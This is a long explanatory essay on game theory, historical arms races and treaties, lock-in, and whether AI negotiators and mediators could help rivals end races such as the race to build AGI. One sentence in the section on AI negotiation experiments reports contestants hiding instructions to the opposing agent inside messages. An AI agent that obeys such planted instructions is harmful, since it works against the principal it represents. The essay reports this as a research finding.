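# Could advanced AI end long-running races and coordination failures, or make them permanent?

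## What is a coordination failure, and when is one locked in?

A coordination failure occurs when everyone makes a sensible choice, but they all like the result less than another they could have reached together. Many coordination failures are races, in which each side spends or risks more to stay ahead of the others. For example, one of two bakeries on a street might start opening on Sundays and take some of the other's customers. The other then opens on Sundays too and wins them back. The bakeries sell about as much bread as before, but both bakers have lost their day off. Either could close on Sundays again, but would lose customers if the other stayed open.

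States and companies run similar races on a larger scale, some for generations. Advanced AI might help rivals end these races by finding deals that people miss or by making promises that people can trust. It might also make the races permanent, and there is already a race to build it. Serious people hold each view, and which is right depends partly on the kind of race.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. AI could be transformative without being general, for instance if it excelled only at research and weapons design. Alignment is how closely an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment in very capable systems, which is why many of the people building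 them quickly think it is dangerous to do so.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each choose to restrain themselves or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which neither side gains by changing alone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025)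 traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised it in 1950 at RAND, the American research institute.

Now lower the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2 and leave everything else as it was.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better to race if B races. But if B holds back, A now gets 3 from restraint and only 2 from racing, so it has no reason to cheat. This game is called a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the two sides reach depends only on whether they trust each other to hold back. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, A's average payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so restraint is better when p is above one half. In the first table, the average payoffs are 3p from restraint and 1 + 4p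 from racing, so racing is better at every p, even if A is certain that B will hold back.

A remedy for one game can therefore fail in the other. Suppose a hotline and an exchange of inspectors convince each side that its rival is holding back. That ends the race in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma each side is now sure that it can get 5 by racing instead of 3 by holding back. A penalty of 3 on anyone who races alone would help there, because it would change the payoffs in the first table to those in the second. A remedy for the prisoner's dilemma can also fail in the stag hunt. Rivals who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can sometimes hold each other to restraint by threatening to race forever after the first breach. That threat deters a side that is tempted to race alone, but two sides stuck in a stag hunt race only because each fears that the other will, and a stronger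 threat adds to that fear.

Some races are not coordination failures, because both sides do better when both race than when both hold back. Game theorists call this a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe AI development. In any single round, two unsafe players get 2 each, while two safe players get only 1 each. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything by the end. Over a whole race, two safe players have an expected payoff of 59 each, while two unsafe players have an expected payoff of 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. If the risk of disaster is above about 13%, both players would do better by playing safe together, so the race is a coordination failure rather than a deadlock.

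### Which game is the race to build AGI?

People who argue about AI policy are often arguing, without saying so, about which table applies. They usually assume the first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that if competitors hold back, a developer that speeds up may capture the whole market, and if they speed up, a developer that holds back becomes obsolete. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the same argument into a formula for two countries, in which each country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety therefore loses ground whatever its rival does, so both do as little safety work as they can. That conclusion follows from the formula, but the paper leaves out accidents that ruin both countries, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a future one.

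Including the risk of an accident can change the answer. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the country that builds AGI first gets a payoff A and the other gets B. If either country hurries, both lose c when AGI arrives, because hasty work endangers everyone. A country that takes its time while its rival hurries still has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. A country that hurries alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With made-up values of 12 for A, 2 for B and 0.2 for x, the gain is 3, so hurrying alone benefits a country only if c is less than 3.

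| Shared cost c | Both restrain themselves | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 6 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 3 | stag hunt |

In both rows, a country that expects its rival to hurry should hurry too, because it will suffer c whether or not it hurries. A large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable but doesn't bring it about.

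A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reduces the question of whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a single threshold. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it, that side gains W with probability 1 − q, and with probability q it loses control and everyone suffers a loss D. Building alone is worse on average than not building when q is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% for someone who thinks them equally large. The post adds that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more. A commenter raised a reasonable objection that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has much to gain personally from building it soon, which increases W and raises the threshold.

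That threshold does not include the damage from losing the race, and the post uses this to answer people who say that losing would be too terrible to risk. This only partly answers them, because the damage still affects how confident each side must be in the other. If the lone restrainer's payoff in the second table falls from 0 to −8, the game is still a stag hunt, but each side must now be more than 90% sure that the other will show restraint before restraint makes sense.

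Others have arrived at the stag hunt through different arguments. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Those assumptions would make a state want to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same assumptions, a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns a payoff of 5 to mutual restraint, 3 to a lone racer and 0 to a lone restrainer. Numbers like these can illustrate a judgement about the dangers but can't establish it.

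*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert, Swoboda and colleagues, 2026) also finds that racing stops being the best choice when losing control would be harmful enough. Their summary, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), adds that the choice depends on how harmful governments believe it would be, and that the major powers, judging by investment and rhetoric, still think the benefits of racing are larger. So governments may be behaving as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma when the danger they face makes it a stag hunt. The two sides may also disagree about which game they are in. Abraham and colleagues assume that they agree, and list this among their model's limitations. If one side believes it is in the first table, it will race regardless, and then its rival does better to race too, however worried it is about accidents.

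### Moloch and the multipolar trap

The best-known popular account of coordination failures is "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He takes the name of Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever sustains a system that everyone in it hates. His plainer term is "multipolar trap". Many parties compete, and one finds that it can get ahead by giving up something valuable, such as clean water or free time. The others must do the same or be driven out. They all end up in roughly the same position relative to each other as before, but without the thing they gave up.

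Alexander gives four reasons why these traps haven't made life much worse. Some competitors have resources to spare. Physical limits make some kinds of ruthlessness counterproductive, since a starved worker produces little. Businesses and politicians usually have to please customers and voters in order to win. People also coordinate through enforced laws and customs. He expects technology to weaken the first three protections, for example when machines replace workers whose needs employers once had to consider. That would leave only coordination, which he doubts would be enough because governments compete with each other. He concludes that only a superintelligence that shares human values and is too far ahead to have rivals could end such traps for good. This would be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

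Not all of his examples need so drastic a cure. Some are prisoner's dilemmas with no authority above the players, such as an arms race between states, and the argument is strongest for these. But he also complains that scientists stay with weak statistical methods, while granting that each would switch if everyone else did. This is a stag hunt, and a shared deadline might be enough to solve it. He also imagines a country where all citizens give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, because the others would kill anyone who stopped or who failed to punish someone who did. If they all stopped on the same morning, no one would have a reason to start again.

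*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, attributes Alexander's pessimism to an assumption that behaviour is wholly selfish, and proposes 95% selfishness instead. One way to test this is to let each side count its rival's payoff at a twentieth of its own. In the first table, mutual restraint is then worth 3.15 and racing alone is still worth 5, so each side still has reason to race. To change that, each side would have to care about the other at least two-thirds as much as about itself. If racing alone were worth only 3.1, a twentieth would be enough, because mutual restraint would be worth more. A little concern for the other side therefore helps when racing alone offers a small gain over mutual restraint, but in Alexander's worst cases the gain is large.

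### What counts as lock-in

Alexander feared traps that never end, or in other words, traps that are locked in. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. Human extinction would be one example. Another, closer to the subject of races, is independent groups setting off to settle space in different directions, after which coordination among them is permanently impossible.

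The philosopher Toby Ord earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it doesn't specify who would be unable to make the change. For example, an institution run by AI systems that its founders built to dislike some reform would be able to carry out the reform but would never do so. The three admit that their own definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision that sticks from a thoughtful society that has made up its mind.

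William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows but finds the word awkward. It suggests that no one can change the situation, yet some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change it at any time and choose not to. Defining lock-in as any state that persists doesn't work well either, because a society could be stuck in a cycle of booms and busts and look different every decade. There is also no precise threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it, so lock-in can't be sharply separated from ordinary cases of early events shaping later ones.

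A race's exit rate, the chance per year that it ends, gives a rough measure of whether it is entrenched or locked in. If the exit rate of a type of coordination failure is constant at h, the share still going after t years is (1 − h)^t. At 2% a year, half are over within about 34 years. At 0.01%, that takes about 6,900 years. A race with a 2% exit rate is entrenched. It resists change and can outlast the careers of everyone who began it, but it could still end. A race with a 0.01% exit rate is locked in on any timescale that a government plans for, though this is still far short of the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind when they write about the lock-in of values. A half-life of a million years needs an exit rate of about 0.00007% a year.

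A nearly permanent race is hard to distinguish from a less durable one by observation. A race with a 2% annual chance of ending has a 36% chance of lasting fifty years, and one with a 0.01% annual chance is almost certain to last that long. Someone who initially thought the two kinds equally likely, and then saw a race last fifty years, should put the chance that it is the nearly permanent kind at only about 73%. Real exit rates also change with new leaders and new weapons, and a technology that cut the annual rate from 2% to 0.01% would lock a race in without any visible change at the time.

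Either a race or its outcome can be locked in. Settlers who scatter through space lock in the competition itself, because nobody can ever again bring them together to negotiate. A race can also end in a result that then becomes permanent. One side might win and use AI to make its position unassailable, or the rivals might sign an AGI-enforced treaty, an agreement carried out by AI systems that all parties have checked and none can redirect alone. MacAskill thinks such treaties are possible in principle, provided that each country could verify that the other's military and police AI was aligned with the treaty. Once the race is over, its exit rate matters little, and the question becomes how easily anyone could leave the outcome. Permanence could be harmful in either case, since the winner might be a tyrant or the treaty a bad bargain. A treaty could be temporary, though. MacAskill expects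 that both sides would often want one merely to avoid the waste of economic conflict or war, and they could agree in advance on when it expires.

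## Why do some races last for generations, and how have others ended?

How long a race lasts depends on what stops the rivals from agreeing to end it. Much of the thinking about this comes from the study of war. Like a race, a war is wasteful because both sides suffer losses to reach a result they could have agreed on without any.

### Why rivals fail to make a deal

The political scientist James Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why sensible leaders ever fight. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 40 to each side on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40. Such deals usually exist as long as war is costly. When sensible leaders do fight, something must have stopped them from finding a deal or trusting each other to keep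 it.

One obstacle is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can get better terms by lying about them. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Russian leaders who intended to back down would have said the same thing, and the German government had already decided to expect bluster from St Petersburg.

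A state can also weaken itself by telling a rival the truth about its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders believed that they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But to convince the Russians, they would have had to explain how they planned to win, which would have made winning harder. Because states can also bluff about their resolve, they try to prove it through actions that a less determined state would avoid, and Fearon lists building weapons as one of them. An arms race can therefore continue partly because rivals use it to learn about each other.

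Even rivals who know everything about each other can face a commitment problem, in which they can't make promises that others will trust because they would later gain by breaking them. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Threatening to retaliate doesn't help, because the one who was betrayed would be dead.

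A shift in power creates the same difficulty. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, with made-up numbers, A and B must divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10. B has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 30% chance next year.

- If B fights now, it gets 130 on average (70% of 200, minus 10).
- If B waits, A can give it at most 100 this year. Next year A needs to offer B only 20, because that is all that fighting would then be worth to B. B gets 120 in total.

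So B attacks, even if A offers it everything this year. Both would do better with a deal that gave B 135 over the two years and A 65, since fighting is worth only 50 to A. But that deal requires A to give B 35 next year, when A could get away with giving 20, and B knows this. B attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect A to attack. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems add more to the risk of war than private information does.

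Fearon's third cause is a prize that the rivals can't divide, such as the throne of Spain. He finds this the least convincing, because the rivals could usually draw lots, take turns or compensate the loser. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Two claimants to a throne could agree to draw lots, but a loser who still had an army might fight anyway.

### Weapons that frighten the other side

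A state that arms only to protect itself can still make its neighbours less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this problem, known as the security dilemma, with the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that the British fleet could seize their trade and colonies in any quarrel.

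Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. If both built, he wrote, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. He still favoured building, because it would be much worse if only Russia did. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

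The dilemma is weaker when defence is easier than attack, and it almost disappears when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Land-based nuclear missiles can destroy each other before launch, so each new one gives the other side a reason to build more. Missiles on submarines are of little use against other submarines, so a state can more safely ignore how many its rival has. The dilemma also depends on how much a state would suffer if it held back alone. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

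Fearon doubts that fear alone would push two states into war if both preferred peace. He thinks a small number of states in a stag hunt should be able to talk their way to the better outcome. Jervis gives two reasons to expect otherwise. Voicing a suspicion makes others more suspicious, and leaders can't bind their successors. Fearon's point is good if each side knows that the other is playing a stag hunt. But a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also claim to want mutual restraint, so talking may not reveal which game the rival is playing.

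### Large groups and early choices

Races with many participants have a further difficulty, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a contribution of $100 produces $1,000 in benefits, which everyone in the group shares equally whether or not they contributed. In a group of five, a contributor gets back $200 and has reason to pay. In a group of a thousand, a contributor gets back $1, so each member prefers to let the others pay. Olson thought that large groups usually need a separate reward for individuals who contribute or a penalty for those who don't. Trade unions, for example, have often made membership a condition of employment.

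*The Tragedy of Productivity* gives working hours as an example of a race with many participants. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week within a century. Output per hour has since risen about eightfold, yet people typically work from 1,350 to over 2,200 hours a year, compared with the 780 that Keynes's prediction implied. The paper argues that a firm that used its gains to shorten hours would lose ground to firms that produced more. Another possibility is that many people prefer extra income to extra leisure. Hours did fall in industrial countries, from over 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000. The paper also cites research that attributes most of the gap between European and American hours to European labour regulation, so rules that apply to every firm may shorten hours even when no firm would do so alone.

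An early choice can also persist because each person who makes it gives the next person a reason to do the same. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that this explains why the QWERTY keyboard lasted. Typists learned the layout that offices had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. In a 1989 model by the economist Brian Arthur, buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Some prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If a buyer's preference is worth 10 and each additional user adds 1, then once chance gives either technology a lead of more than 10 users, everyone chooses it from then on, even if it is the worse of the two.

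The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) that the main example was wrong. The best-known evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from a poorly controlled US Navy study that probably involved the keyboard's inventor, August Dvorak. A government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a better standard existed, someone could profit by helping people switch, for instance by selling it cheaply at first. Their reply is strong for keyboards and other products but weaker for arms races, because no company can own mutual restraint and profit from selling it.

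### What happens to those who abstain

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt powerful technologies even when they would rather do without them. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that technology itself only creates the option. Groups that keep abstaining eventually lose their resources to those that don't, as in Scott Alexander's multipolar trap.

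His example is Japan, which had isolated itself for over two centuries and had no defence against modern weapons. On 14 July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry landed there with four American warships and a letter demanding that the country open its ports, as The Diplomat's *Perry in Japan, War in the Pacific and the Rise of China* (2016) recounts. Within 15 years, Japan had begun a desperate effort to catch up.

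In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable & how to shape AI development anyway*, a summary of the interview with excerpts, Dafoe says that despite competition, people can still influence how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first. He also thinks that many claims of path dependence are overstated, because the technology that won was often the more practical one. He expects breakthroughs to arrive within a certain window. Some ideas in AI had to wait for computing to become cheap, but once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, someone was likely to find them.

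The Japanese case also shows that abstaining can work for a long time. Japan's isolation lasted until a country with much better weapons was determined to end it. Dafoe's argument requires at least one competitor to go ahead, so it doesn't rule out an agreement to abstain among everyone able to compete. Japan signed such an agreement in 1922, when it was one of the world's leading naval powers.

### Four ways out

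| Exit | What changed | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Attack across the Pacific became harder for both sides | Until the end of 1936 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors could check that a whole class of missile was gone | From 1988 to 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Staying out became costly, joining became cheaper, and every country joined | Since 1989, and still in force |
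| End of footbinding in China | Families stopped together, so their daughters could still marry | No return since the early twentieth century |

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive battleships. Under the Washington treaty, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. As Jervis explains, this left the Japanese fleet too weak to defeat the Americans far from home, and left the Americans without secure bases from which to attack Japan. Battleships also took years to build and were hard to hide. During the negotiations, American codebreakers read Japan's instructions to its delegates, so the American negotiators knew Japan would accept the three-fifths ratio it was publicly resisting.

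The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the countries competed in building those instead. At a conference in London in 1930, Japan asked for 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and its spokesman said that American insistence on 60% looked like a wish to remain able to attack. Japanese forces invaded Manchuria the next year. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The bargain had made both countries safer while both were content with what they held, but it offered little to a government that wanted to expand.

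The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. A complete ban was simpler to verify than a numerical limit would have been, because a single missile was proof of a breach. Inspectors visited bases and watched the gates of a missile plant in each country around the clock.

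The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American intelligence officials later dated the first flight tests to the late 2000s. If they were right, the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery, was probably several years. It isn't clear that continuing the inspections after 2001 would have shortened the lag, since inspectors mainly visited sites that each side had declared. The number of parties had also become a problem. China had never signed the treaty and was building many missiles of the kind it banned, and American officials gave this as a further reason for leaving in 2019.

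The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Each country gained from other countries' restraint whether or not it joined, so Olson's argument implies that many would free-ride. The protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions made joining worthwhile for each country once enough others had joined. The restrictions thus turned something like a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. It also helped that chemical companies could sell substitutes.

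Every country eventually ratified the protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. There has been cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and the next year others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Scientists could detect the cheating because a gas released anywhere eventually reaches monitoring stations elsewhere.

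Footbinding is the clearest case of a trap that ended once enough people left it together. Chinese families broke and bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that each family did so because men would not marry women with natural feet, so a family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's prospects. From the late nineteenth century, reformers formed associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second pledge mattered as much as the first because it guaranteed that the girls would have husbands. In one rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to almost none by 1919.

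The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer a serious alternative to Mackie's account in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). They argue that foot-binding kept girls sitting at handwork such as spinning, and that it ended when factory cloth made that work unprofitable. If they are right, Mackie's account gives the pledges too much credit. But the two explanations are compatible, since families would have found it easier to pledge once girls' handwork was worth less.

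We can't tell from these four cases how often such attempts succeed, because they are famous partly for having worked. But they suggest why some races stay ended. Once natural feet no longer harmed a girl's prospects, nobody had a reason to bind them again, and once companies had replaced CFCs, most had little reason to go back. Warships and missiles remained useful to any government that broke the agreement, so the naval and missile treaties depended on governments still wanting to keep them.

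### Groups that manage without a ruler

Ending these races did not require a world government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many smaller examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishermen used to fight over the best places to set their nets. After some years of experiment, they agreed on a list of sites and drew lots for them at the start of each season. Each boat then moved to the next site every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The rule was easy to enforce because a fisherman assigned a good site would be there to use it, and would object if someone else had taken it.

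The Swiss village of Törbel has limited grazing on its shared mountain pastures for about five hundred years. No one may send up more cows in summer than they can feed through the winter, and an official fines those who do. Ostrom described both groups that failed and groups that lasted, and found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, users who watched each other, and penalties that started small and increased with repeated offences.

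Her cases are evidence against the view, which Alexander comes close to holding, that only a power above all the competitors can end such traps. They are weaker evidence against his pessimism about states, because fishermen can see each other's boats, a small fine is enough to correct most of them, and a village can survive a summer in which someone cheats. States may not detect a breach for years, and the first serious breach could be fatal.

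To raise the exit rate of an entrenched race, AI would have to reduce at least one of these obstacles:

- Rivals gain by bluffing about their strength and intentions, so they miss deals that both would accept.
- A side that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's bargain.
- Defensive preparations look like preparations for attack, and a breach can stay hidden for years.
- A side that holds back alone may lose too much to recover.
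- With many parties, some can benefit from the others' restraint without sharing its cost, and one outsider can undo an agreement.

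## Can AI help rivals find deals they now miss?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people who harm one another would bargain their way to a solution if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a factory's smoke dirties the sheets at the laundry next door. The smoke costs the laundry 100, and a filter would cost the factory 60. If the law allows the smoke, the laundry can pay the factory 80 to fit a filter, which leaves each of them 20 better off. If the law gives the laundry a right to clean air, the factory has to fit the filter at its own expense. The air ends up clean in both cases, and the law only determines who pays for the filter.

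Now suppose haggling and drawing up a contract would cost 50. The filter is worth only 40 to the two businesses together, so if the law allows the smoke, the laundry puts up with it. Economists call the expenses of making a deal transaction costs. Coase knew they are often large, and with thousands of neighbours instead of one laundry, they usually prevent a deal.

In a race, each side harms the other by trying to get ahead, so rivals might be able to make a deal too if bargaining were easy enough. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for the British government agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines a world where everyone has an AI agent that bargains for them all day. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity.) The agent of a family with an asthmatic child would quote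 diesel trucks a high price for using the street, and each truck's agent would either pay or take another route. If a neighbour went into labour, the agents would drop the price to clear her way to hospital. Krier expects people to begin with office thermostats and household chores, and thinks the method might one day help with disputes between states.

### What AI negotiators could make cheaper

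In an arms race, the rivals already know who the other side is, but in larger coordination failures, people who would stop together may never find each other. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes AI helpers that constantly search for people with compatible wishes and tell each only enough about the other to decide whether to talk. Reformers' associations in China did this kind of matching by hand for families that wanted to stop binding their daughters' feet and needed to find like-minded families with sons.

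An agent also has to learn what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wants. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) compares the two sides of a house sale. The seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while the buyer may care about schools, noise, light and dozens of other things, some of which the buyer has never put into words. An agent could notice that the buyer keeps choosing houses near parks, and ask about it.

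Agents could also ask questions that people avoid because asking reveals something about them. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, a job applicant wants to know about maternity leave but fears what the employer will infer. If every applicant's agent asks every permitted question, the employer can infer nothing from the question. Similarly, a government that asks about peace terms may look weak. If both sides' agents routinely explored terms, asking would reveal much less.

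The largest gain may come from searching for package deals. Suppose states A and B must settle two issues. A values getting its way at 80 on the first issue and 20 on the second, and B's values are the reverse. Splitting each issue down the middle gives each state 50, but if each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, each gets 80. People can find this deal themselves when there are only two issues, but ten issues with five options each allow almost ten million packages. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes that AI systems search through many such agreements and work out what different coalitions would think of them. One use it lists is finding alternatives to racing for AI laboratories and for nations.

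Drafting agreements would become cheaper too. An AI system could check that both parties read a clause the same way before they signed. Cheap AI arbitration, another of Forethought's proposals, might also make possible deals that people now avoid because a dispute would cost too much. But Forethought concedes that current systems can't weigh conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world.

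Disputes over how to divide the gains are harder for AI to resolve, because whatever one side gets the other loses. A's negotiator might accept only an equal split, while B's insists on a split in proportion to military strength. Even if each faithfully represents its principal, they can end up in a conflict that both principals wanted to avoid. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) warns of catastrophic failures of this kind between AI systems, even well-aligned ones. It recommends that developers settle the matter beforehand by building either compatible systems or a single joint one, which would itself require a deal between rivals.

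### What the experiments found

The best-known test of AI mediation used the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments in which small groups, 5,734 people in total, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote an opinion. One language model then drafted several group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the group with the statement predicted to win a vote, then revised it after members criticised it.

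Group members preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points over the process, whereas Tessler and colleagues found no such effect when people only shared their opinions.

56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants without professional training. A more serious limitation, for anyone hoping to end a race, is that nobody in these groups had much to gain by bluffing, since exaggerating an opinion about the voting age wins no money or territory.

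Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked closer to a real conflict. They used language models and repeated rounds of voting to help 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final statements. Reaching that level of agreement during the war in Gaza is impressive, but peacebuilders are easier to bring together than most people in either society, and these participants had no power to make concessions.

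Tests of whether such tools work are still rare, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics in the Habermas Machine study but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation, not replace it. This objection matters in practice for rivals because officials who spent months arguing over a treaty understand why each concession is there, and they will have to defend it at home.

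Researchers have more data on AI systems that bargain with each other. A researcher interviewed in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* calls negotiation between agents "surprisingly feasible", after a few years in which language models went from barely following a conversation to negotiating a whole deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents whose instructions were written by contestants in an international competition. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, though dominant agents were good at claiming a large share. Some contestants used tricks that work only on machines, such as hiding instructions to the other agent inside a message.

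Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace*, to test how well AI customers and AI businesses find each other. The best models came close to ideal results when the search was easy. They did much worse as the number of options grew, and tended to accept the first offer they received, so a business gained far more by answering quickly than by making a better offer. Newer models may have lost this habit, but the experiment shows that an agent with time to compare a thousand offers won't necessarily do so.

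### The gap that faster bargaining leaves

Even perfect negotiators would miss some good deals, however fast they worked, because neither side knows what a deal is worth to the other. Suppose a seller owns something that a buyer might want. Each knows only its own value for the thing, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They should trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, which happens half the time. If they always did, the average gain would be 1/6, counting the cases with nothing to gain as zero.

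Suppose an AI mediator now asks the buyer and seller for their values, orders a trade if the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two. If the buyer answers honestly, a seller whose true value is 0.4 earns 0.09 on average by also answering honestly. If the seller claims 0.6 instead, it loses some sales but gets a better price on the others, and earns 0.12 on average. The buyer has a matching reason to understate its value.

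In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described an equilibrium in which both sides shade their answers and trade only when the buyer's true value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. For example, a seller with a value of 0.4 claims about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 claims about 0.48. The mediator sees no room for a deal, so both lose their share of a 0.2 gain.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure can capture the whole gain if either side may walk away and no outsider puts in money. In this example, the best procedure yields an average gain of 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile trades, though these are the ones with the least to gain.

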